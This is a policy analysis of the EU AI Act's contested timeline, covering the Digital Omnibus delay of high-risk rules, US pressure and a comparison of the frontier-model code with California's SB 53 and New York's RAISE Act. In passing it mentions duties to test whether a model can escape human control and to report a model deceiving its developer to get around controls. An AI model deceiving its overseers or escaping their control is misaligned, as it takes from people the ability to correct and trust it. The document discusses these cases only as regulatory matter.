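4. A delay costs little compared with what it gains.

The signatories argued openly for the first two and implied the third. They hardly discussed the fourth, since they described the benefits of a delay but none of its drawbacks.

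The signatories had a strong case for delaying the high-risk rules. At a Commission press briefing on 4 July, a journalist said that the technical standards were not expected until summer 2026, which would have left companies a few weeks at most before the duties began. He also said that Commissioner Virkkunen had told Politico that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. That principle would have moved the start of the high-risk rules to about summer 2027, a delay of one year rather than two.

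The premise behind the calls for a pause was true for frontier models on 3 July, but mostly false once the overdue code came out on 10 July. Its three chapters gave model developers roughly what the missing standards were supposed to give makers of high-risk systems. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson on digital policy, said at the briefing that the standards helped "especially and essentially" with the high-risk rules.

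The best evidence that the AI Act overlaps with other EU laws is the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a note that the Polish government wrote while it chaired the Council's meetings. For example, a company that uses AI to allocate tasks to workers must assess the risks every year under the AI Act and every two years under the EU's law on platform work. The note also describes a tension between the AI Act's aim of encouraging AI development and data protection law, which requires companies to collect as little personal data as they can. Apart from Commission officials, the only participants it lists from its April round table were industry associations, so it probably covers the burdens more fully than the reasons for them.

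None of the note's ideas for simplifying the AI Act concerns models with systemic risk. The conflict with data protection law does affect frontier developers, but delaying Article 55 would not resolve it, because data protection law would still apply to their training data. The duty to test whether a model can escape human control also overlaps little with other laws, so there is little duplication to remove.

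Alexandru Voica of the AI company Synthesia told Sifted that without a common baseline each member state would enforce the rules differently. The worry was reasonable for high-risk systems. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) reported that in September 2025 it was still unclear in most member states which authority would supervise companies. The worry doesn't apply to frontier models, which the Commission alone supervises.

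One argument for a pause is that companies have too little time to comply. The high-risk rules affect many companies, many of them small and without a legal department. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the MEP Axel Voss, said in Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer, said in the same article that regulators can deal with such a problem without changing the law. For example, data protection authorities gave companies some time to adjust after two court rulings disrupted the rules on sending personal data abroad.

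Frontier developers were in a better position. There were only a handful of them, and several already had their own safety frameworks. They had only three weeks between the final code and the start of their duties, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. A careful company may dislike being in breach of the law even when nobody can punish it, but that is a much smaller problem than a fine and should hardly take two years to fix.

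If the EU delays the high-risk rules, an employer can keep using a biased recruitment tool without the checks the Act requires. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, but they may be harder to enforce. Other laws offer much less protection against the gravest risks of frontier models. It is hard to think of another EU law that would require a developer to find out, before release, whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

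The delay would also have lasted longer than two years in practice. Suppose lawmakers had moved every date for general-purpose models by the same amount:

| Step | Actual date | With a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin for new models | August 2025 | August 2027 |
| Commission can impose fines | August 2026 | August 2028 |
| Older models must comply | August 2027 | August 2029 |

Every model released before August 2027 would then have counted as an older model, so a developer could have sold a new frontier model in the EU in July 2027 and had two more years before Article 55 applied to it.

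The case for a pause is therefore fairly good for high-risk systems, though for one year rather than two, but poor for frontier models. The signatories asked for both pauses in one letter, so the stronger request lent support to the weaker one.

### The Commission's refusal

The Commission rejected the pause the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," Regnier told reporters, according to the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He explained that Parliament and the member states had written the deadlines into law and that the Commission had to enforce them. The Commission can't move a legal deadline by itself, but it can propose a law that does, and Regnier said in the same answer that a simplification package would follow later that year.

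A month earlier, the Commission had sounded more open to a delay. At a ministers' meeting on 6 June, Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were late, the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Around the beginning of July, she promised a decision by the end of August. Reports differ on what the decision would depend on. Heise reported that she would consider a delay only if the code was late, whereas Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* linked the decision to the standards for high-risk systems. When journalists asked Regnier on 4 July whether her promise still stood, he did not withdraw it.

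So the refusal was firm for the August 2025 deadline but much less firm for the August 2026 one. There was hardly time anyway to pass a law in the four weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules but not the duties on frontier models.

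Model developers did get some leniency. Kroet reports in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that Google and others had asked for a grace period to comply with the code. Regnier told her that officials were considering implementing the code at the end of 2025, well before the first possible fines. The Commission later promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith, which served much the same purpose as a grace period. This leniency did far less damage to the law than a formal delay would have, because the duties still began on time.

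### What each government asked for

| Government | Date in 2025 | Request | Would it delay frontier-model duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | June | Postpone rules where standards or similar tools are missing | Reportedly, if the code was late |
| Czechia | June | Postpone everything not yet in force by two years | Yes |
| Sweden | June | Pause until common standards exist | Unclear |
| Poland | September | Suspend penalties for high-risk systems for 6 to 12 months | No |
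| Denmark | October | Pause because standards for high-risk systems are late | No |
| France and Germany | November | Delay high-risk rules by one year | No |

Poland put pausing the AI Act on the EU ministers' agenda for 6 June. The EU had just used a stop-the-clock law to postpone its sustainability rules for companies, and a Polish note suggested doing the same for digital laws. Bertuzzi's *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (2025) reported that Poland was particularly concerned about high-risk uses and smaller companies. Bird & Bird's *AI Act from timelines to tensions* (2025) adds that Poland had reportedly also proposed postponing the rules for general-purpose models if the code was not ready in time.

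Dariusz Standerski, the Polish deputy minister who chaired the meeting, thought it would be difficult to choose a new date. He told Bertuzzi that some people feared enforcement would never happen if it depended on a condition, such as finished standards. Others feared that a fixed six-month delay would leave everyone in the same situation as before. He thought a 12-month delay would be "in vain" if nobody did anything in the meantime.

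Czechia made the broadest request. Jan Kavalirek, its deputy minister of industry and trade, argued at the June meeting that private companies needed more time because the requirements were so large and complex. He proposed a two-year delay, which would have covered the duties on general-purpose models due eight weeks later.

Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, was the first head of government to call for a pause. VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out* quotes him telling the Swedish parliament that it was "confusing" for the Act to take effect without common standards. That reason applies best to the high-risk rules, but he seems to have been speaking about the whole Act. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative in the European Parliament, wanted to pause only "certain parts".

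By autumn, the requests had narrowed. Denmark, which took over the Council presidency from Poland in July, argued for a pause because the standards for high-risk systems were late. "It's our fault if we're not ready," its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said in October (Stieffatre, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*). Germany had said at the June meeting that it was "very open" to a longer timeline, according to PYMNTS. In November, the French digital minister told a conference in Berlin that France and Germany backed a delay for the high-risk rules alone (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime*).

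The change most likely came because the code had been published and the duties on general-purpose models had begun. Delaying those duties would then have meant suspending rules that were already in force and that most large Western developers had just agreed to follow. If the drafters had missed August as well, Poland's reported condition would have been met, and the duties on frontier models might well have been postponed with the rest. Finishing the code in July, even in a weaker form than its critics wanted, probably helped to protect Article 55.

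### Draghi's narrower pause

Draghi treated the code as a reason to leave the rules on general-purpose AI models alone. In a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025, he said that the code and the Commission's guidelines "have clarified responsibilities" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He wanted to pause only the next stage, on high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He set no end date, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn much about the drawbacks of those rules before they apply.

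Draghi also said in the speech that regulators should rely on "ex post assessment", judging a model by what it can do in practice and by risks that have already become apparent. This could matter more for frontier safety, because the code requires a company to assess a model and find the risks acceptable before releasing it. A regulator can order the maker of a biased recruitment tool to correct it, and the victims can seek redress, but correction would come too late if a model had helped someone start an epidemic. Draghi didn't develop the idea, and he may have meant only that officials should look at what a model can do rather than at how much computation went into it, which would be compatible with testing before release.

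### The replies of those who opposed a pause

EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), sent to Virkkunen and two other commissioners on 9 July 2025, opposed any delay. Its signatories were 43 organisations, including Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and The Future Society, and nine academics and other experts. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, and asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

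They also called it "especially regrettable" to use the late standards as a reason for delay, because they held companies mainly responsible for the lateness. If they are right, a pause would reward companies for being slow and give them a reason to be slow again. The letter cites an investigation into industry's influence on the standards by Corporate Europe Observatory, one of its signatories, but offers no separate evidence that companies caused the delay. A small manufacturer with no seat on a standards committee would face the same deadline whoever was at fault.

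Their warning about reopening the law is more persuasive, and it applies to frontier models too. Once the Commission proposes to change a date, Parliament and the member states can propose other changes to the same law. The signatories pointed to the EU's sustainability rules, where they thought a simplification package had gone far beyond its original aims. Similarly, an amendment meant only to help medical device makers could have become an opportunity to raise the compute threshold or weaken Article 55.

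Opposition to a pause also came from outside campaign groups. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López Águeda, supported simpler rules but told the June meeting that the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them. Zenner thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans after "just a little bit of opposition". IAPP's *Will the EU pause the AI Act* described the more practical worry that a pause would politicise a technical process when many companies had already begun to prepare.

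Talk of a pause can slow the preparations that would make a pause unnecessary. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe called this a "vicious circle" after a round table in September 2025, because member states that expect a delay may put off appointing the authorities meant to enforce the rules. Virkkunen had described a similar effect on companies in June, saying that uncertainty over the dates was making them less willing to engage with the process.

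## The Digital Omnibus and what it delayed

On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after ruling out a pause, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would postpone part of the AI Act. In the EU, an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The package also included a second omnibus on data protection. Commissioner Virkkunen said the extra time would let officials finish the standards and guidelines that companies needed. "This is not about backing down from the rules," she told reporters, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

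### The Commission's case

The European Commission's *Forslag til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets forordning* (2025), the Danish version of the proposal, gives two main reasons for the delay. Member states were late in appointing the authorities and testing bodies for high-risk systems, and the harmonised standards for those systems did not exist yet. Companies had made much the same points in their 2025 campaign for a pause. The Commission initially estimated that the proposal could save businesses and public authorities between €297 million and €433 million.

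The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, although 43 organisations had asked for one in July. It argued that the changes were technical and left no policy options to compare. That argument is hard to accept for the delay. Lawmakers could have chosen six months, a year or no delay, and each choice would expose people to unchecked recruitment or credit-scoring software for a different length of time. The Commission did receive 513 replies to a call for evidence that autumn, but collecting opinions does not replace assessing the harm a delay could cause.

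### From a conditional date to a fixed one

The AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system used as a safety component in one of these products can also be high-risk.

The proposal gave neither group of rules a definite start date. *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* (Borg Bugeja, 2026) explains that the Annex III rules would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and the Annex I rules twelve months after. Without a confirmation, the Annex III rules would still have begun by December 2027 and the Annex I rules by August 2028.

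If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 February 2027, recruitment tools would have had to comply from 1 August 2027, four months before the latest possible date. A confirmation after early June 2027 would not have changed their deadline, because the latest possible date would have come first.

A conditional date has the advantage of ending the delay once the problem behind it is solved. But companies might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have set the start date for a law that Parliament and the member states had passed. Parliament's draft amendments of February 2026 accepted a delay but rejected the link to a Commission decision, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The Council presidency also proposed fixed dates that month.

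Under the final law, the rules start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the latest months the Commission's proposal allowed. Companies therefore got both certainty and the full delay. Even if the standards are ready early in 2027, job applicants will have to wait until December for the protection. The delay for Annex III is 16 months, longer than the year France and Germany had asked for and shorter than the two years business leaders wanted.

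### What the member states asked for

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments from 21 of the 27 member states on the presidency's February draft. Seven of those states made general comments.

Denmark and Ireland both supported fixed dates. Denmark wanted a "targeted extension of deadlines" to remain the main aim of the law, and asked for guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before they began. Denmark did not fully get this, because the final law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them, only three months before the Annex III rules start. Ireland also worried about banks, and asked for talks with the sector if banks could not feasibly meet the August 2027 deadline.

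Estonia objected to a different part of the proposal. The AI Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and the Commission wanted to replace this requirement with a duty on governments to encourage AI training. Estonia wanted governments to support companies in training their staff instead of taking over the task. Under the final law, companies must still support their employees' AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

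The governments disagreed most about a Spanish proposal to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Ireland supported a ban that also covered child sexual abuse material, if lawmakers drafted it carefully. Slovenia supported Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law, and Belgium agreed with the aim but did not want it to slow the omnibus. Finland opposed adding new bans because it feared they would push the law's adoption closer to August 2026, and companies needed to know well in advance which rules would apply.

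Several of these positions were provisional. Germany was still examining the draft, and Estonia had not finished its negotiating mandate. The governments were working quickly because the old date for high-risk systems was five months away.

### The new bans

Spain's proposal largely succeeded. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the omnibus, adds two prohibitions to the AI Act from 2 December 2026. One concerns systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material.

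The bans cover more than apps made for these purposes. A company may not market a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. A business or authority that uses a system breaks the bans only if it uses the system to produce the material. According to a recital, the bans should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

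Rights groups had failed to get both kinds of material onto the code's list of compulsory risks. The omnibus regulates finished systems, which fits the drafters' view that other laws should cover such harms. But it also gives the rights groups a binding prohibition, when they had only asked for a duty to assess the risk.

### Adoption and the new timetable

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but disagreements over Annex I delayed it, according to another commentary on Mondaq. They had a draft agreement by 8 May, the date on their working document, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed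 on 29 June.

The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes made after the negotiators' agreement as mainly technical. If adoption had taken another week, the Annex III rules would have applied from 2 August until the new law took effect.

| Duty | Old date | New date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
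| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Late standards, guidance and national authorities |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The same, with more time for products as before |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Time to adapt without disrupting the market |
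| The same marking, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | No extension |
| General-purpose models new to the market | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Already in force |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | No extension |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged | No extension |

The delay for high-risk systems will have effects long after 2027. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to launch the tool before August 2026 to qualify for the exemption. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act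 After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies considering an early launch that a later redesign would bring the system under the rules. This may give some companies a reason not to fix a flawed design.

The law also changes what the AI Act requires. It takes machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write comparable ones into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only makes a product more convenient does not count. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers of other products can skip parts of the AI Act because another law protects people equally well. Companies with up to 750 employees may use simpler documentation.

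### What changed for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets out the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56, and the omnibus amends only one paragraph of these, Article 56(6) on codes of practice. The amendment ends approval by implementing act and makes the Commission alone responsible for assessing a code. The AI Board, which previously shared in the assessment, now gives an opinion. The omnibus does not change the definition of systemic risk, the threshold of 10^25 operations, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, or Article 101 on fines for model providers.

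Two amendments elsewhere in the Act also affect model developers. One lets them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a model. The other introduces a fine for developers that supply a model for use in someone else's high-risk system. The Act already required these developers to agree in writing what information and technical help they would provide. Once the high-risk rules apply, they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking this requirement.

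The omnibus changed much more for the AI Office than for model developers. The office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. The office is also responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, such as an assistant inside Facebook. National authorities keep responsibility for certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts.

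For the systems it supervises, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can order the company to give access to a system and to preserve documents. If the company promises to correct a problem, the office can make that promise binding. It can also impose a penalty for each day that the company fails to cooperate or comply, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, this would be

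0.05 × €20,000,000,000 / 365 ≈ €2.7 million a day.

The new powers cover systems, but the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns models, so the office must still use its older powers to enforce Article 55. It cannot search a developer's premises merely because it suspects the developer tested a model badly.

Cases about systems and cases about models may overlap, because the same engineers often work on both a chatbot and its model, and the same documents often cover both. The office may use what it finds in an investigation of a system only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the duties on models. The wording therefore seems to let the office use a document from a chatbot inspection in a case about the model. A company would probably challenge this in court.

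### Whether the frontier dates were ever in play

Little evidence suggests that lawmakers considered moving the dates for frontier models. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, before the Commission made its proposal, and the proposal's explanatory memorandum describes them as already applying. None of the seven governments that made general comments in February 2026 asked to delay those duties or the fines that were to start that August. A government or political group may have raised the idea elsewhere in the negotiations, but nothing in the final law reflects it.

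During the Council's talks, Germany suggested extending a deadline in Article 113(b), the clause that contains the August 2025 date, to give member states more time to settle their national supervisory structures. Ireland asked the other member states to consider the suggestion, which was unrelated to AI models. The clause did not change.

The August 2026 date was more vulnerable. Fines for model providers start then because it is the AI Act's general start date. The simplest way to delay the Act would have been to move that date, which would have delayed the fines too, perhaps without much debate about frontier safety. Lawmakers instead set new dates only for the three sections on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that most of the Act still applied from 2 August 2026.

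### A limited correction or a precedent

For frontier models, the omnibus was a limited correction that left the main duties and their dates unchanged and strengthened the regulator. The delay for high-risk systems responded to a real problem. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the postponement inevitable because companies could hardly have met the August 2026 date.

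Some people who wanted a lighter AI Act were disappointed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks they only gave the EU more time. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

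The worry is that this delay will make the next one easier to obtain. Officials and standards bodies were late, companies asked for more time, and lawmakers postponed the deadline a few days before it arrived. Companies that waited avoided the cost of preparing early, and those that did prepare gained little from it, so more companies may wait next time.

Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on standards. But August 2026 was a fixed date too, and the supporting material is late again. As of 20 November 2026, the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, four months after the consultation on them closed. The omnibus includes a recital telling the Commission to have such support ready in time, but companies and citizens cannot enforce a recital. If Raposo is right that the law left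 the underlying problem unsolved, companies will have the same complaint in 2027.

Reopening a law for one purpose also lets lawmakers change it for others, as opponents of a pause warned in 2025. The omnibus proposal was mainly about delay and paperwork, but the final version also moved machinery outside the main high-risk rules, which is the kind of change opponents feared. It also added two new bans. A future majority could use another reopening to weaken Article 55, and could cite this omnibus as precedent for skipping an impact assessment.

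The delay sets a much weaker precedent for frontier models than for high-risk systems. The main reason for it was missing standards, and frontier developers already have a code to follow. Most of their duties are also in force, so lawmakers would have to suspend or repeal them openly. The exception is models from before August 2025, which have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Postponing that deadline could matter a good deal, even though it would look like a small technical change, because newer versions of an old model may also benefit from the transitional period.

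### Further reviews

The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* reports that the Commission proposed six omnibus packages between August 2025 and July 2026. Of the digital package, it lists only the AI part as already in force, so lawmakers were apparently still working on the rest.

The Digital Fitness Check, a Commission review of the EU's digital laws as a whole, could lead to further amendments to the AI Act. The Commission mentioned the review in the November 2025 proposal but does not seem to have published any conclusions yet. The Commission might find that the rules for frontier models work well or that they overlap too little with other laws to need simplifying. It could also recommend changes to the rules, which Parliament and the member states would then have to debate.

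The Act itself provides for two later reviews. By November 2028, the Commission must report on its delegated powers, which include the power to change the 10^25 threshold. Parliament or the Council could then stop those powers from being renewed in August 2029, after which changing the threshold would require a new law. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029.

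## American opposition and American rules that overlap with the code

The US federal government abandoned its rules for frontier models while the EU was still writing its own. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of very powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three weeks later, at the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation, according to AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025).

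### The letter about the draft code

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the third draft of the code. The mission opposed adopting the code in its current form, as Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. The letter is not public, but a person who knew its contents told Bloomberg that the mission called the code excessively burdensome and wanted the EU to pause the rollout of the entire AI Act until it had dealt with the American concerns (*US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, 2025).

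Neither request succeeded, since the code came out in July and the duties on general-purpose models began in August. It is harder to say whether the letter changed the code's wording. The letter responded to the third draft, so it can't explain earlier cuts, such as the removal of the performance indicators, but the political climate might. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the EU would give way to both the Trump administration and company lobbyists.

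The cuts the drafters made after April, such as removing a fixed security benchmark, are more plausible as concessions to Washington. But American companies wanted lighter duties too, and the drafters made some other duties stricter in the same months, which one would not expect if they were rewriting the text to please Washington.

Letting companies commit to only part of the code is a procedural concession that fits the theory somewhat better. In May 2025 an AI Office official said that nobody had yet proposed this (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). By the end of July xAI had committed to only part of the code, but nothing public indicates that the US government had asked for the option.

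The same official saw no change in how American companies dealt with the code after Trump took office, though an official was unlikely to admit otherwise while the code was being drafted. Still, Meta, at least, did not need the mission's encouragement to object. Kroet notes that Joel Kaplan had already said in February, two months before the letter, that Meta would not sign the version then under discussion.

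### Trade threats and the fine on Google

Trump treated EU digital law as a trade dispute from the start of his second term. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the EU's technology rules were "a form of taxation", Bloomberg reported. That August he threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or laws on online platforms and digital markets. The AI Act was secondary to his main EU targets, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat their competitors.

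The threats grew sharper in July 2026, when the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Lawmakers had already passed the omnibus, and the Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August as planned, so no change in the Act can be traced to this dispute.

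The omnibus as a whole is also weak evidence of American influence. Europeans had their own reasons for wanting its main delay, and the law did almost nothing for frontier developers, whose duties the US mission had complained about.

However, pressure can have effects that don't appear in any legal text. A Commission that fears tariffs may enforce the existing law timidly or decide not to propose a new one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article from September 2026, which reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly because they were weighing the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of doing so if other countries did not follow. American retaliation is presumably one of these disadvantages, but European companies would worry about stricter rules at home even if the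 US government were friendly.

In November 2026 the US took a less confrontational approach, seeking to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider pact on economic security. EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to the risk that the pact would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A commitment in such a pact could constrain future EU rules more than public criticism does, because EU governments would have agreed to it.

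### What the American rules require

American states were meanwhile passing their own frontier safety laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has enacted SB 315. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of the three laws call them the strongest of their kind in the country. The statement does not describe the terms of the Illinois law, and the table below omits that law.

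The closest federal equivalent to the code is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models have systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Developers above the same two thresholds | The six companies that signed |
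| Published framework | Goes to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Yes, except for sensitive passages | Yes, except for sensitive passages | No legal duty |
| External audit or evaluation | Outside evaluators for most new frontier models | Not required; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Not required | An external auditor, by voluntary promise |
| Incident reporting | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | No legal duty |
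| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |

The EU's rules cover more models than the two state laws. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is subject to the AI Act's stricter duties but to neither state law. The AI Act also has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with a very capable model has nearly the same duties as Google.

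The state laws are stricter than the code about publication, which campaigners in Europe fought for and only partly won. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks on their websites, while under the code a company may publish only a summary or nothing. Europeans can read the California document too, but if a company gives the AI Office a different version, the public has no way to compare the two.

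The code is furthest ahead on external evaluation. A developer can satisfy SB 53 by stating that no outsider tested its model. The accord includes an external auditor, but the companies face no legal consequence if they fail to provide one. An auditor may also check only whether a company followed its own procedures, not whether its model can be made to help with a cyberattack.

For incident reporting, the definitions matter more than the deadlines. If criminals stole a model's parameters and nobody was hurt, a signatory of the code would have to report the theft within five days. California's SB 53 covers such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. But SB 53 requires a report, even if no harm has occurred, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under the code,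 such a near miss might lead only to an updated Model Report.

The penalties are very far apart. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns SB 53's maximum of $1 million in

$1,000,000 / ($20,000,000,000 / 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.44 hours,

or about 26 minutes, against eleven days for the EU's maximum. A Californian fine could still embarrass a company, and several violations add up, but it would not by itself change the decision to launch a profitable model.

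Meta signed the accord in Washington after refusing to sign the EU's code, which it had called legally uncertain and too broad. Nobody can enforce the accord, so neither objection applies to it. Meta's signature therefore doesn't show that it would now accept the code.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the attempt depends on judges or Congress. Most federal laws need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) describes this threshold as an obstacle to Democrats who want to regulate AI, and it is equally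 an obstacle to Republicans who want to override the states.

The sponsors do not think their laws are enough. In their September statement, they asked the developers to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify, because they thought governments were likely to move too slowly. They added that such an agreement should not replace government action.

### Where the similarities come from

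Under both the code and the state laws, developers are expected to write down how they will recognise a dangerous model and what they will do about one. SB 53 covers three of the code's four compulsory risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. It leaves out the fourth, large-scale manipulation. American legislators may have copied the EU, which published the code's first draft in November 2024, ten months before SB 53 became law.

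The order of events makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, requiring written safety protocols, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024, before the code's first draft existed. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk. The code's drafters openly drew on these company practices when they chose the compulsory risks.

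SB 53 lacks some of the code's distinctive features, such as the lower compute threshold and the compulsory outside evaluators, which also suggests that California did not use the code as its model. The two texts overlap most where they codify practices the companies already had. The influence of California's law on New York's is clearer, because New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act after passing it to bring it closer to SB 53.

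The code could still have had a smaller influence. American legislators could read the EU's drafts, and companies that had agreed to follow the code would have found it awkward to call a weaker Californian law unworkable, though that effect would not show in the law's text.

The drawback of this common origin is that when a law mostly codifies what leading companies do, their current habits become the standard for what is reasonable. Both the EU and the states also let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. But the overlap makes the rules harder to remove. A developer that wanted to stop writing a safety framework would now have to wait for both the EU and California to change their rules.

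### The search for an international agreement

In the autumn of 2026 the EU tried to get other countries to accept similar rules. On 22 September more than 20 leaders at the UN General Assembly issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", led by Finland and Norway. They asked for mandatory safety testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution to set standards, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Von der Leyen signed the call, which is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

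On the same day, Trump told the Assembly that the US rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Commissioner Virkkunen replied at a conference soon afterwards that the EU would keep seeking an agreement. Uuk reports that she argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, the Commission renewed its push for a global pact, thinking a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would help, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

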